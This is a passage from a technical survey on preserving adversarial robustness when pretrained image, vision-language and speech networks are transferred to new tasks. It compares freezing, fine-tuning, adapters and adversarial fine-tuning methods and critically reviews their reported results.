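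*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of changed images on a much larger scale. It tested 706 robust networks, without retraining them, on 23 altered versions of the original data, including corrupted images and newly collected photographs of the same classes. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and 27 points for ImageNet networks at 4/255.

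Clean accuracy also falls on such images, but robustness falls more. In the most robust CIFAR-10 network tested, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0% and robust accuracy from 70.7% to 44.4%. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack fell from 76% to 58%. This agrees with the noise and blur experiments, in which retraining the final layer did not prevent the loss.

For most of the altered datasets, a network's robust accuracy on the altered images was close to a linear function of its robust accuracy on the originals. If this trend continues far beyond any network in the study, a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original images would have an expected ceiling on the altered ones of 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. There were exceptions to the general pattern, such as a CIFAR-10 network that lost 46 points of robust accuracy under one kind of noise, when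 the average loss was 9.

### Larger backbones and other kinds of task

Larger backbones can fail in a way the sensitivity score does not show. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) tested DINO, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet to keep the features of attacked images close to those of clean ones, then froze it and added a linear classifier for CIFAR-10.

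Clean accuracy was 91%. It fell only to 73% under an attack that moved the features as far as possible, which is how one estimates the sensitivity score, but to 2% when PGD targeted the classifier's own loss with the same budget of 8/255. A smaller movement of the features can do more harm than a larger one. For example, if the decision boundary lies 1 unit to the right of an image's features, moving them 1.5 units to the right changes the prediction, while moving them 3 units upwards does not.

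The same backbone also failed on other tasks, such as labelling every pixel of a scene. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the data used for robust fine-tuning and the data of the new tasks. As evidence, they cite STL10, whose images come from ImageNet. Robust accuracy on it rose from 0% to 23%. However, clean accuracy was 97%, so attacks still changed about three-quarters of the correct answers to wrong ones, and the mismatch cannot be the only cause.

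Limiting feature movement worked better for CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned it to minimise

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ the original one. This keeps attacked features close to the original clean ones, so other systems can use the new encoder without any retraining. They put it into LLaVA, an open model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. Averaged over four tasks, LLaVA's score under attack at 4/255 rose from 1.0 to 26.3, while its clean score fell from 76.2 to 65.0.

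Staying close to the original features may also limit robustness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped this requirement and trained LLaVA's other parts to work with a new robust encoder, as *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had also proposed. To choose the encoder, they fitted a linear map from each candidate's features to CLIP's and measured how robustly the mapped features could classify images from text descriptions. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale image-text data did well, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

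This test predicted which encoders would make LLaVA robust. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about images was on average 11.7 points higher with the best encoders than with encoders tied to CLIP's original features. This suggests that broad pretraining reduces the task shift, since fewer new images are unfamiliar. But the web-scale encoders were also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

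In theory, freezing the parameters need not reduce robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies simplified transformers that adapt to a new task from clean examples in their input, without changing any weights. With enough layers, their robust error approaches the lowest possible value, even on tasks absent from pretraining. But all the tasks come from one family of Gaussian distributions, so the result does not cover a shift as large as the one from ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST.

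In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) based a training method for speech models on the same comparison between feature movement and distance to the boundary. Each new task learns a linear classifier and a weighted mix of the backbone's layers, so they trained the backbone to keep the features of every layer steady, using recordings unrelated to the later tasks. The attacks could change a recording by up to about 3% of its size.

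With Wav2Vec2, a widely used speech backbone, this reduced feature movement by 82%, whereas stabilising only the last layer reduced it by 38%. Average robust accuracy over four tasks, including recognising keywords and identifying speakers, rose from 2% to 46%. Reducing movement further did not always help. One variant reduced it by 93% but lost 21 points of clean accuracy and gained only 14 points of robust accuracy, presumably because the features had become less informative.

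Mousavi and colleagues then trained the classifier to keep clean recordings farther from the decision boundaries, which raised robust accuracy to 50%. Adversarial training of the whole network on each task reached 63%. The frozen backbone kept about four-fifths of that robust accuracy without any adversarial examples from the new tasks.

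## Fine-tuning a robust network on clean data

Freezing a robust backbone preserves some robustness but often limits clean accuracy, because the backbone cannot adapt to the new task. Fine-tuning on clean images lets it adapt. It minimises

$$\min_{\theta,\,W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L\left(W g_\theta(x),\, y\right)\right],$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the backbone $g$ alone. This loss depends only on the features of clean images. Two backbones that agree on every clean image have the same loss, even if an attack barely moves the features of one and moves those of the other a long way. Adversarial training had kept clean and adversarial features close together, but nothing in the new loss does, so the clean-adversarial gap can reopen as the weights move.

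The missing constraint only makes a wider gap possible. Something must also push the weights in a harmful direction, and the feature account suggests what. Take two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a score $f$ with the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$. Suppose the score includes a term $w\,b(x)$, where $b(x)$ measures a faint pattern and adversarial training has left its weight $w$ at 0. The gradient of the clean loss is

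$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - p_y(x)\right)\, y\, b(x)\right],$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the pattern predicts the label on images that the network is still unsure about, the gradient is negative and training raises $w$. An attack that can shift $b$ by 0.04 can then lower the score of a positive example by $0.04w$. The factor $1 - p_y(x)$ also means that the push should be weak on images the network already fits and stronger on a new task.

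### Cases where fine-tuning narrows the gap

Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on the same backbones, tasks and attack budgets as before (8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one). They also tried linear probing followed by fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning starts from a trained final layer instead of a random one. The last column shows how far an attack could move the features.

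| Backbone → new task | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.98 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 94.2% | 3.9% | 8.93 |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 93.9% | 1.4% | 6.44 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | Linear probing | 84% | 56.2% | 2.11 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.1% | 40% | 6.68 |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 95% | 36% | 4.27 |
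| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | Linear probing | 78.5% | 56.8% | 1.05 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 90.1% | 7.5% | 6.86 |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 89.2% | 27.1% | 3.02 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 92.4% | 15.8% | 15.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 98.6% | 38.4% | 12.6 |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 98.5% | 44.5% | 9.8 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | Linear probing | 87.2% | 0% | 53.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.7% | 63.5% | 9.0 |
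| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 95.6% | 73.9% | 5.1 |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | Linear probing | 91.2% | 85.3% | 2.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 93.9% | 85.8% | 3.8 |
| | Probing, then fine-tuning | 93.9% | 85.9% | 3.9 |

As expected from the mechanism, full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 backbone on CIFAR-10 removed nearly all its robustness. Clean accuracy rose by 23 points and the sensitivity score rose about ninefold.

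Clean fine-tuning doesn't always widen the gap. Fine-tuning the ImageNet backbone on clean CIFAR-10 images lowered the score and more than doubled robust accuracy, and fine-tuning it on Fashion-MNIST raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%. Across the six pairs, full fine-tuning raised every score that started below 3 and lowered both that started above 15. The ImageNet backbone's features were already unstable on the enlarged small images, so fine-tuning could not make them much less stable. Training on clean images may have reduced the instability because features that change erratically on unfamiliar images also predict their class poorly, though Nern and colleagues did not test this.

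The counterexample used an attack budget of only 1/255, an eighth of the budget used on the other backbone, and the fine-tuned ImageNet network might do much worse at 8/255. The improvement on CIFAR-10 also depends on the measure. The network resisted more attacks after full fine-tuning than after linear probing, but the attack raised its average loss by 4.39 rather than 4.14, so its mistakes were probably more confident.

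Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before transfer may indicate when fine-tuning preserves more robustness than linear probing. The results fit this, but six pairs from two backbones are not much evidence for a general rule.

### Retraining more of the network

In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) froze the early layers of adversarially trained networks and fine-tuned the rest on clean images, gradually increasing the number of fine-tuned blocks. They transferred one network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy kept rising as they fine-tuned more blocks. Robust accuracy, measured against 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, rose at first but soon fell, and ended close to zero.

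Chen and colleagues attribute the initial rise in robust accuracy to better clean accuracy, since an image that the network misclassifies without an attack cannot count as robust. Their CIFAR-10 results support this. Fine-tuning six blocks instead of four raised clean accuracy from 83.22% to 86.92% and robust accuracy from 25.23% to 25.38%, while the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 30% to 29%. With eight blocks, clean accuracy reached 90.82%, but robust accuracy dropped to 18.54% and that share to 20%.

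The clean loss does not constrain how the network behaves on adversarial inputs, but freezing layers partly does, because a frozen layer's function stays fixed for both clean and adversarial inputs. Training each additional block removes part of this constraint, which is consistent with the later collapse.

Shafahi and colleagues saw a similar collapse in robustness in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* when they retrained blocks of a network on its original task, but they had first reset those blocks to random weights. Their experiment therefore does not show that gentle fine-tuning on the original task would destroy robustness.

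### Reducing differences before and after the frozen layers

Chen and colleagues proposed two remedies, neither of which needs adversarial examples from the new task. The first changes the original adversarial training. If the last $k$ of $L$ layers will later be fine-tuned, it adds a penalty on the distance between clean and adversarial features at the output of the first $L-k$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}} \sum \left\| f^{(L-k)}(x) - f^{(L-k)}(\tilde{x}) \right\|_2.$$

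Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}}$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss, $\tilde{x}$ is the adversarial version of $x$, $d$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty narrows the gap between the clean and adversarial features that the fine-tuned layers will receive. The method's practical weakness is that whoever pretrains the network must choose $k$ before knowing how many layers a later user will want to fine-tune.

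The second remedy limits how much the fine-tuned layers can enlarge the remaining differences. If layer $l$ can enlarge a difference between two inputs by at most a factor $\Lambda_l$, its Lipschitz constant, then the whole network can enlarge it by at most the product of these factors. Three layers that each double a difference can turn 0.1 into 0.8. For a linear layer with weights $W^l$, the factor is the largest singular value $\sigma(W^l)$. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the weights of each fine-tuned layer with

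$$W^l_* = \beta\,\frac{W^l}{\sigma(W^l)}, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

With $\beta = 1$, three such layers cannot enlarge a difference of 0.1, and with $\beta = 0.4$ they shrink it to at most 0.0064. In residual networks, the skip connections are modified to average the two paths instead of adding them.

| Method, CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Four blocks, clean / robust | Six blocks, clean / robust | Eight blocks, clean / robust |
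|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.22% / 25.23% | 86.92% / 25.38% | 90.82% / 18.54% |
| Limit on later layers | 83.72% / 26.29% | 86.87% / 27.95% | 90.92% / 29.97% |
| Feature penalty and limit | 85.51% / 28.47% | 87.79% / 30.94% | 91.30% / 29.34% |

With eight blocks, the limit alone raised robust accuracy by more than 11 points without lowering clean accuracy. Adding the feature penalty helped with four and six blocks but not with eight. Chen and colleagues explain that constraining the early features matters less when more of the network changes afterwards.

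With eight blocks and the feature penalty, robust accuracy rose from 17.62% at $\beta = 1$ to 21.60% at $\beta = 0.6$ and 29.34% at $\beta = 0.4$. Setting $\beta = 1$, which only prevents the later layers from enlarging differences, was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

It is also not obvious why stronger shrinking should help, since predictions would be just as easy to change if it shrank the differences between classes as much as those caused by an attack. It may help because a faint pattern needs an unusually large weight to influence a prediction, and the limit prevents any direction from getting one. But the theoretical limit does not cover BN layers, which can enlarge a difference again, so the Lipschitz argument supports the method less well than the experiments do.

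### Learning without forgetting

An earlier remedy lets the whole backbone change but penalises changes in its output. Shafahi and colleagues adapted it from learning without forgetting, a method for teaching a network a new task while preserving what it learned before. They minimise

$$L\left(W g_\theta(x),\, y\right) + \lambda \left\| g_\theta(x) - g_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|_2,$$

where $\theta_0$ contains the original robust weights. A large $\lambda$ makes the method behave much like linear probing, while a value near zero makes it ordinary fine-tuning.

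The penalty compares old and new features only on clean images. A network could in principle match the old features exactly on those images and still lose all its robustness. But weights that reproduce the old features on tens of thousands of images have probably not changed much, so the features of adversarial images may stay similar too.

Shafahi and colleagues also applied the method without changing the task, fine-tuning a robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images. This separates the effect of clean training from that of a new task. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

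| Old task → new task | Backbone unchanged, clean / robust | $\lambda = 0.01$, clean / robust | $\lambda = 0.001$, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 59.87% / 22.76% | 59.87% / 24.10% | 60.17% / 24.31% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | 58.48% / 15.86% | 63.32% / 15.68% | 73.30% / 1.92% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 72.05% / 17.70% | 77.73% / 17.55% | 86.15% / 4.70% |

With a penalty of 0.01, the network gained about five points of clean accuracy on each new task and lost almost no robustness. With a penalty of 0.001, it lost most of its robustness on the new tasks. That penalty did no harm when the task stayed the same, and even at 0.00001 the network kept 21.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100.

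Training on clean images is therefore not enough to destroy robustness quickly. The training task also seems to have to change the network's features, as learning new classes does even when the images come from the same collection. This is consistent with the two-class example, where the gradient is small on images that the network already classifies confidently. But the comparison covers only one training schedule, and Shafahi and colleagues kept the BN parameters fixed while the backbone changed. Longer training or changing the BN parameters might still remove robustness on a familiar task.

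Chen and colleagues got a less favourable result when they repeated the method, transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The strongest penalty they tried gave 74.87% clean and 17.59% robust accuracy, and the weakest gave 89.87% and 0.22%. Ordinary fine-tuning of four blocks beat the strongest penalty on both measures. Their own method with eight blocks had about 29 points more robust accuracy than the weakest penalty, at a similar clean accuracy. Freezing early layers constrains adversarial features as well as clean ones, which may explain much of the difference.

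Preserving old features also helps only if they suit the new task. *BIRD* (2025), which proposes transferring behaviour by matching the structure of representations, argues that learning without forgetting relies on robust features generalising across domains, and that they do so only after pretraining on large and diverse datasets. When Chen and colleagues moved a network from German traffic signs (GTSRB) to house numbers, robust accuracy was 1.08% with learning without forgetting, 6.08% with ordinary fine-tuning of six blocks, and 15.26% with their method.

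### Freezing batch normalization

Fine-tuning can also change a backbone through its BN layers. Even when an early layer's filters are frozen, its stored means and variances normally adjust to the new images. Chen and colleagues compared letting these statistics adjust with keeping the old ones. They then also froze the learned scales and offsets in the later layers while training the other weights there.

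| Transfer (blocks fine-tuned) | Early statistics updated, clean / robust | Early statistics kept, clean / robust | Later scales and offsets also frozen, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 (8) | 91.17% / 14.36% | 90.86% / 14.89% | 90.84% / 18.54% |
| CIFAR-10 → GTSRB (6) | 93.02% / 30.22% | 89.29% / 32.22% | 88.94% / 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN (6) | 95.29% / 3.88% | 95.24% / 9.22% | 94.86% / 11.52% |
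| CIFAR-10 → SVHN (5) | 93.47% / 4.71% | 92.92% / 12.45% | 92.10% / 14.16% |

Keeping the early statistics more than doubled robust accuracy on house numbers and lowered clean accuracy only slightly. On traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy by only two points and lowered clean accuracy by nearly four. In the transfer to CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference, and freezing the later scales and offsets mattered more.

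Chen and colleagues consider these results consistent with the two-domain hypothesis, which links BN statistics to robustness. But updating the statistics replaces values estimated during adversarial training on the old dataset with values from clean images of the new one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the clean-adversarial gap from that of the difference between datasets. The uneven gains suggest that the datasets matter. For example, if the new images vary less in some channel, BN will divide by a smaller standard deviation and enlarge the effect of an attack, even if the filters stay the same.

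The CIFAR-10 results also partly explain the baseline in Chen and colleagues' comparison of remedies. Their "ordinary" fine-tuning already froze BN's scales and offsets, so its robust accuracy with eight blocks is 18.54%, higher than the 14.36% they got when BN could change freely.

### Adapters and vision-language models

Large networks have made full fine-tuning expensive, and people now often train only a small set of additional parameters. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

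$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A rank-8 correction to a 768-by-768 matrix has 12,288 parameters, while the full matrix has 589,824. Training so few parameters does not guarantee that the network stays robust, because a low rank limits how many directions the correction acts in, but not how strong it is. Even a rank-1 correction can greatly enlarge a perturbation that lies in the wrong direction.

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness while they fine-tuned vision transformers on clean images. They compared seven methods, including full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA and BitFit, which changes only the network's bias terms (the constants its layers add). On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps under full fine-tuning, BitFit, LoRA and another adapter method. Robust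 accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 rose to about 25% after about 400 steps, then fell to about 10%. It fell slightly more gradually with LoRA and the other adapter than with full fine-tuning or BitFit.

Their starting network had been pretrained on 14 million images without adversarial training, so it had little deliberately trained robustness to lose. The rise and fall in robust accuracy still fit the feature account. At first, training adjusts the new parameters to use the existing features, which raises both clean and robust accuracy. Later, according to Li and colleagues, the network gains its last few points of accuracy from non-robust features. The trade-off was mild on CIFAR-10, whose classes all occur in the pretraining data, and steeper when the network had to distinguish 200 species of birds.

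No method was best on every dataset. Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy it reached during training. BitFit scored highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter, a kind of adapter with fewer parameters, scored highest on the three harder datasets. Full fine-tuning scored 0.26 on Caltech-256, above LoRA at 0.23, and 0.11 on CIFAR-10, above Compacter at 0.09. These scores don't support Li and colleagues' description of full fine-tuning as among the worst methods on every dataset. Training fewer parameters is therefore not a reliable way to preserve robustness.

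They also offer a linear model in which full fine-tuning lets a classifier rely on more non-robust features, each more weakly correlated with the label. Full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight, which leaves all predictions unchanged, but the derivation wrongly treats the doubled weights as if they added new, independent features. The experiments do not depend on this derivation.

Results for the image encoder CLIP also show that small updates offer little protection. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) reports that CLIP had 29.19% accuracy under attack on Caltech-101 after clean LoRA tuning, compared with 72.86% after LoRA tuning on adversarial examples. These figures compare two tuning methods, so they do not measure how much robustness the clean tuning removed.

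In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to robustness transfer. They adversarially pretrained a CLIP encoder on web-scale data and connected it to the language model in LLaVA. They then trained one version of LLaVA on clean images, with the image encoder frozen as usual, and others on adversarial images. The table gives accuracy on questions about images.

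| Image encoder and later training | Clean | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, clean images | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Robust encoder, clean images | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Robust encoder, adversarial images at 4/255 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Robust encoder, adversarial images at 8/255 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Clean training with the robust encoder kept most of the accuracy at 4/255, although it changed how a large language model used the image features. Adversarial training added at most 5.3 points at that budget and 11.3 points at 8/255. Some of this gain may come from changes to the encoder, which Wang and colleagues also updated during adversarial training, at a twentieth of the usual learning rate.

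## Fine-tuning with adversarial examples

Robust fine-tuning is adversarial training on the new task, starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Pretraining can therefore affect the result only through those initial weights. The network trains on the kind of input it will face under attack, so a mismatch between training and test inputs is no longer an obvious reason for failure.

The initial weights matter a lot when the new dataset is small. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, from standard ImageNet weights, and from ImageNet weights already robust at 4/255. They tested the resulting models with ten-step PGD at 8/255 on everyday objects (Caltech-256), 200 bird species (CUB-200) and 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs).

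| Starting weights | Caltech-256, clean / robust | CUB-200, clean / robust | Stanford Dogs, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.99% / 31.78% | 12.38% / 3.73% | 7.27% / 3.59% |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 64.66% / 39.86% | 53.30% / 19.68% | 41.99% / 13.32% |
| Robust ImageNet | 75.90% / 48.37% | 65.74% / 26.60% | 60.09% / 19.80% |

Starting from robust weights gave the best results in every comparison. But starting from ordinary pretrained weights, which are not robust, still achieved about half or more of the improvement in robust accuracy that robust weights gave over random ones. Much of the benefit therefore comes from general image features.

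### Keeping the old statistics

Liu and colleagues first tried to preserve the robustness of the pretrained network by penalising changes in its features, as in learning without forgetting, or by mixing pretraining images into the new training set. On CIFAR-10, neither method improved clean or robust accuracy. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspected these constraints were too strong, so their method, TWINS, preserves only the batch normalization (BN) statistics. It runs two branches that share their weights outside the BN layers.

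1. For each mini-batch, PGD attacks the adaptive branch, which normalizes with statistics from the new task.
2. Half of the resulting images go through the adaptive branch. The other half go through the frozen branch, which normalizes with the means and variances from adversarial pretraining.
3. The weighted sum of the two losses updates the shared weights.
4. After training, only the adaptive branch makes predictions.

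Both branches of TWINS receive adversarial images, unlike in mixture BN. TWINS therefore separates the old dataset's statistics from the new one's, and does not directly address the gap between clean and adversarial inputs.

Averaged over five datasets, TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.18 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.21 points compared with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The change in robust accuracy ranged from a gain of 3.26 points on CIFAR-100 to a loss of 0.49 on CUB-200. These figures come from the better of two runs. When Liu and colleagues averaged three runs, clean accuracy still rose on every dataset, but the mean robust gain was only about 0.5 points, with losses of about one point on Caltech-256 and 1.4 on CUB-200.

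TWINS also reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images late in training. On average, robust accuracy dropped 1.6 points from its best value to its final value with adversarial fine-tuning and 0.4 points with TWINS.

To test whether the pretraining statistics mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced them in the frozen branch with neutral ones (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Clean and robust accuracy both fell below those of full TWINS. But neutral statistics amount to no normalization, so the pretrained filters receive inputs on a different scale from those in pretraining. The drop therefore shows that the pretraining statistics suit the pretrained weights, but not that they contain special information about robustness. On some datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, the neutral version still beat adversarial fine-tuning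 on clean or robust accuracy, a gain that the pretraining statistics cannot explain.

### A larger effective learning rate

Liu and colleagues traced this remaining benefit to the size of the gradients. In an ordinary BN layer, multiplying a weight vector $w$ by a constant $c > 0$ changes nothing, because the layer divides by a standard deviation that has also grown by $c$. It follows that

$$L(cw) = L(w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla L(cw) = \tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(w).$$

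If the weights double in length, the gradient halves, and each training step is a quarter as large relative to the weights. The frozen branch divides by a fixed number, so its gradients do not shrink this way. In practice, TWINS had much larger gradients than adversarial fine-tuning, without a clear increase in their relative variation. Its weights also moved away from the starting point faster. This resembles training with a higher learning rate, but without the usual instability.

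Part of the improvement might then be possible without the old statistics. Weight decay can partly test this because it shrinks the weights, which raises the effective learning rate of an ordinary BN network. The results below are for CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

| Weight decay | Adversarial fine-tuning, clean / robust | TWINS, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 68.51% / 25.45% | 71.64% / 24.65% |
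| 0.0001 | 69.48% / 23.47% | 70.72% / 26.73% |
| 0.001 | 67.92% / 26.69% | 70.74% / 26.69% |
| 0.01 | 66.48% / 27.16% | 65.74% / 27.81% |

TWINS's 3.26-point gain over adversarial fine-tuning, the largest in the main comparison, appears only at a weight decay of 0.0001. At 0.001 the two methods tie on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, TWINS was more robust at all four settings, so weight decay cannot explain everything. Learning rates may also contribute. A search over settings gave TWINS a learning rate three times as high as adversarial fine-tuning's on CIFAR-10 and Stanford Dogs, where its robust accuracy rose, and about a third as high on CUB-200, where its robust accuracy fell. Better optimisation probably accounts for a good part of the robust gain, but nobody has compared the two methods at matched learning rates.

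### Separating the two objectives

Another possible obstacle is that the clean and robust objectives push the backbone's weights in different directions. Many fine-tuning methods use the TRADES loss, which adds a penalty to the clean loss when the network's predictions change under attack. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) found that the gradients of these two terms with respect to the backbone had very low cosine similarity. The similarity was higher in TWINS, which was also more robust.

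The gradients of the clean term and the penalty could conflict even if the gap between clean and adversarial images were small, because the clean term rewards correct answers while the penalty rewards only consistent ones. For example, a network that gives every image the same label satisfies the penalty perfectly. Low similarity between the two gradients therefore does not necessarily mean that clean and adversarial images require different features.

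AutoLoRa sends adversarial images $\tilde{x}$ through the backbone alone and clean images through the backbone plus a low-rank correction $BA$. With $f_\theta$ now standing for the whole classifier, it minimises

$$\lambda_1 L\left(f_{\theta+BA}(x), y\right) + (1-\lambda_1)L\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y\right) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, f_{\theta+BA}(x)\right),$$

where KL measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities. The clean loss updates the correction but not the backbone, which learns about clean images only by matching the corrected network's predictions. The correction is no longer needed after training.

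The weights of the three terms change automatically with the share $a$ of clean training images that the corrected network classifies correctly. They are set by $\lambda_1 = 1-a$ and $\lambda_2 = 6a$. At 30% accuracy, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 1.8, and at 90% they are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training therefore starts with an emphasis on the clean task and moves towards robustness.

With a robust ResNet-18, AutoLoRa's robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 1.8 points higher than that of TRADES fine-tuning and 1.2 points higher than that of TWINS across six datasets. Its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower than that of TWINS. Xu and colleagues picked the best epoch by robust accuracy on the test images, which inflates every method's results. They also gave AutoLoRa an automatic learning rate, but adding one to TWINS did not make it more robust, so the gain probably comes from the separate branch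 or the changing weights. They did not test those two individually.

### Training the final layer first

A new final layer starts with random weights, so the first gradients that reach the backbone are partly arbitrary and may damage its robust features. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains the final layer first, on adversarial examples with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tunes the whole network adversarially. This method is called robust linear initialization (RoLI). The table shows results for a robust Swin transformer under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

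| New task | Full fine-tuning, random final layer, clean / robust | Final layer only, clean / robust | RoLI, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02% / 59.12% | 84.16% / 37.30% | 94.18% / 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36% / 35.62% | 67.65% / 25.46% | 76.25% / 37.38% |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35% / 49.13% | 81.79% / 54.47% | 83.78% / 55.42% |
| CUB-200 | 70.83% / 31.55% | 69.88% / 24.56% | 74.28% / 32.03% |
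| Stanford Dogs | 65.85% / 24.79% | 91.55% / 45.45% | 91.55% / 45.57% |

The average gain comes largely from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose by almost 21 points. That dataset takes its images from ImageNet, so the task is not very new to this backbone, and updating the backbone gave almost no gain over training the final layer alone. On the other datasets, RoLI raised robust accuracy by between 0.5 and 6.3 points. With three methods that update only a few parameters, however, it lowered robust accuracy on CUB-200 by 1.5 to 4.2 points.

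Hua and colleagues also tried to separate inherited robustness from newly trained robustness by comparing clean and adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust network. On Caltech-256, they attributed 99% of robust accuracy to the new adversarial training under full fine-tuning, but only 13% under linear probing. The comparison probably understates how much robustness full fine-tuning inherits, because clean fine-tuning destroys robustness that adversarial fine-tuning might have kept, and they counted all of it as new.

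Much of RoLI's benefit seems to come from starting with a trained final layer, whether or not that layer is robust. When Hua and colleagues first trained the layer on clean images, robust accuracy on Caltech-256 rose from 49.13% to 52.85%, more than half of the gain from RoLI, which reached 55.42%. On CIFAR-10, though, a clean-trained layer barely helped. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* found that fast one-step attacks work about as well as PGD in RoLI's first stage.

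CLIP does not need a new final layer, because it classifies images by comparing them with text. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images with its original loss, which falls as each image matches its own caption more closely than the others in the batch.

### Starting from a non-robust network

Earlier studies concluded that robust pretraining was essential, but most published backbones are not robust. When Hua and colleagues froze an ordinary backbone and trained the final layer adversarially, robust accuracy stayed below 5%. Xu and colleagues found that TRADES fine-tuning of an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 13.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pretraining against perturbations of 1/255 raised this to 26.33%, and pretraining at 8/255 raised it to 31.44%. AutoLoRa reached 27.21% from the ordinary network, so switching the fine-tuning method helped about as much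 as pretraining at 1/255. On a dataset of textures, however, no method exceeded 10% when starting from an ordinary network.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, by Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, examined this failure with six non-robust backbones and five datasets. Even clean accuracy was often far lower after adversarial fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning, which they called suboptimal transfer. In their first experiments, with two of the backbones, a perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and a budget of 4/255 always reduced it by at least 10.

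The networks were slow to start learning, whereas in clean fine-tuning accuracy rose from the first epoch, or pass through the training data. At a fixed budget of 4/255, validation accuracy first exceeded 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Stanford Cars (196 car models), and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft (100 aircraft variants). Training lasted 50 epochs, so a late start left little time to learn. Longer delays correlated strongly with lower final accuracy.

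Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with clean images and raises the attack budget gradually. If the final budget is $\varepsilon$, the budget at epoch $t$ is

$$\varepsilon \cdot \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right).$$

It stays at zero until epoch $T_1$, then rises in a straight line and reaches its full value at epoch $T_2$.

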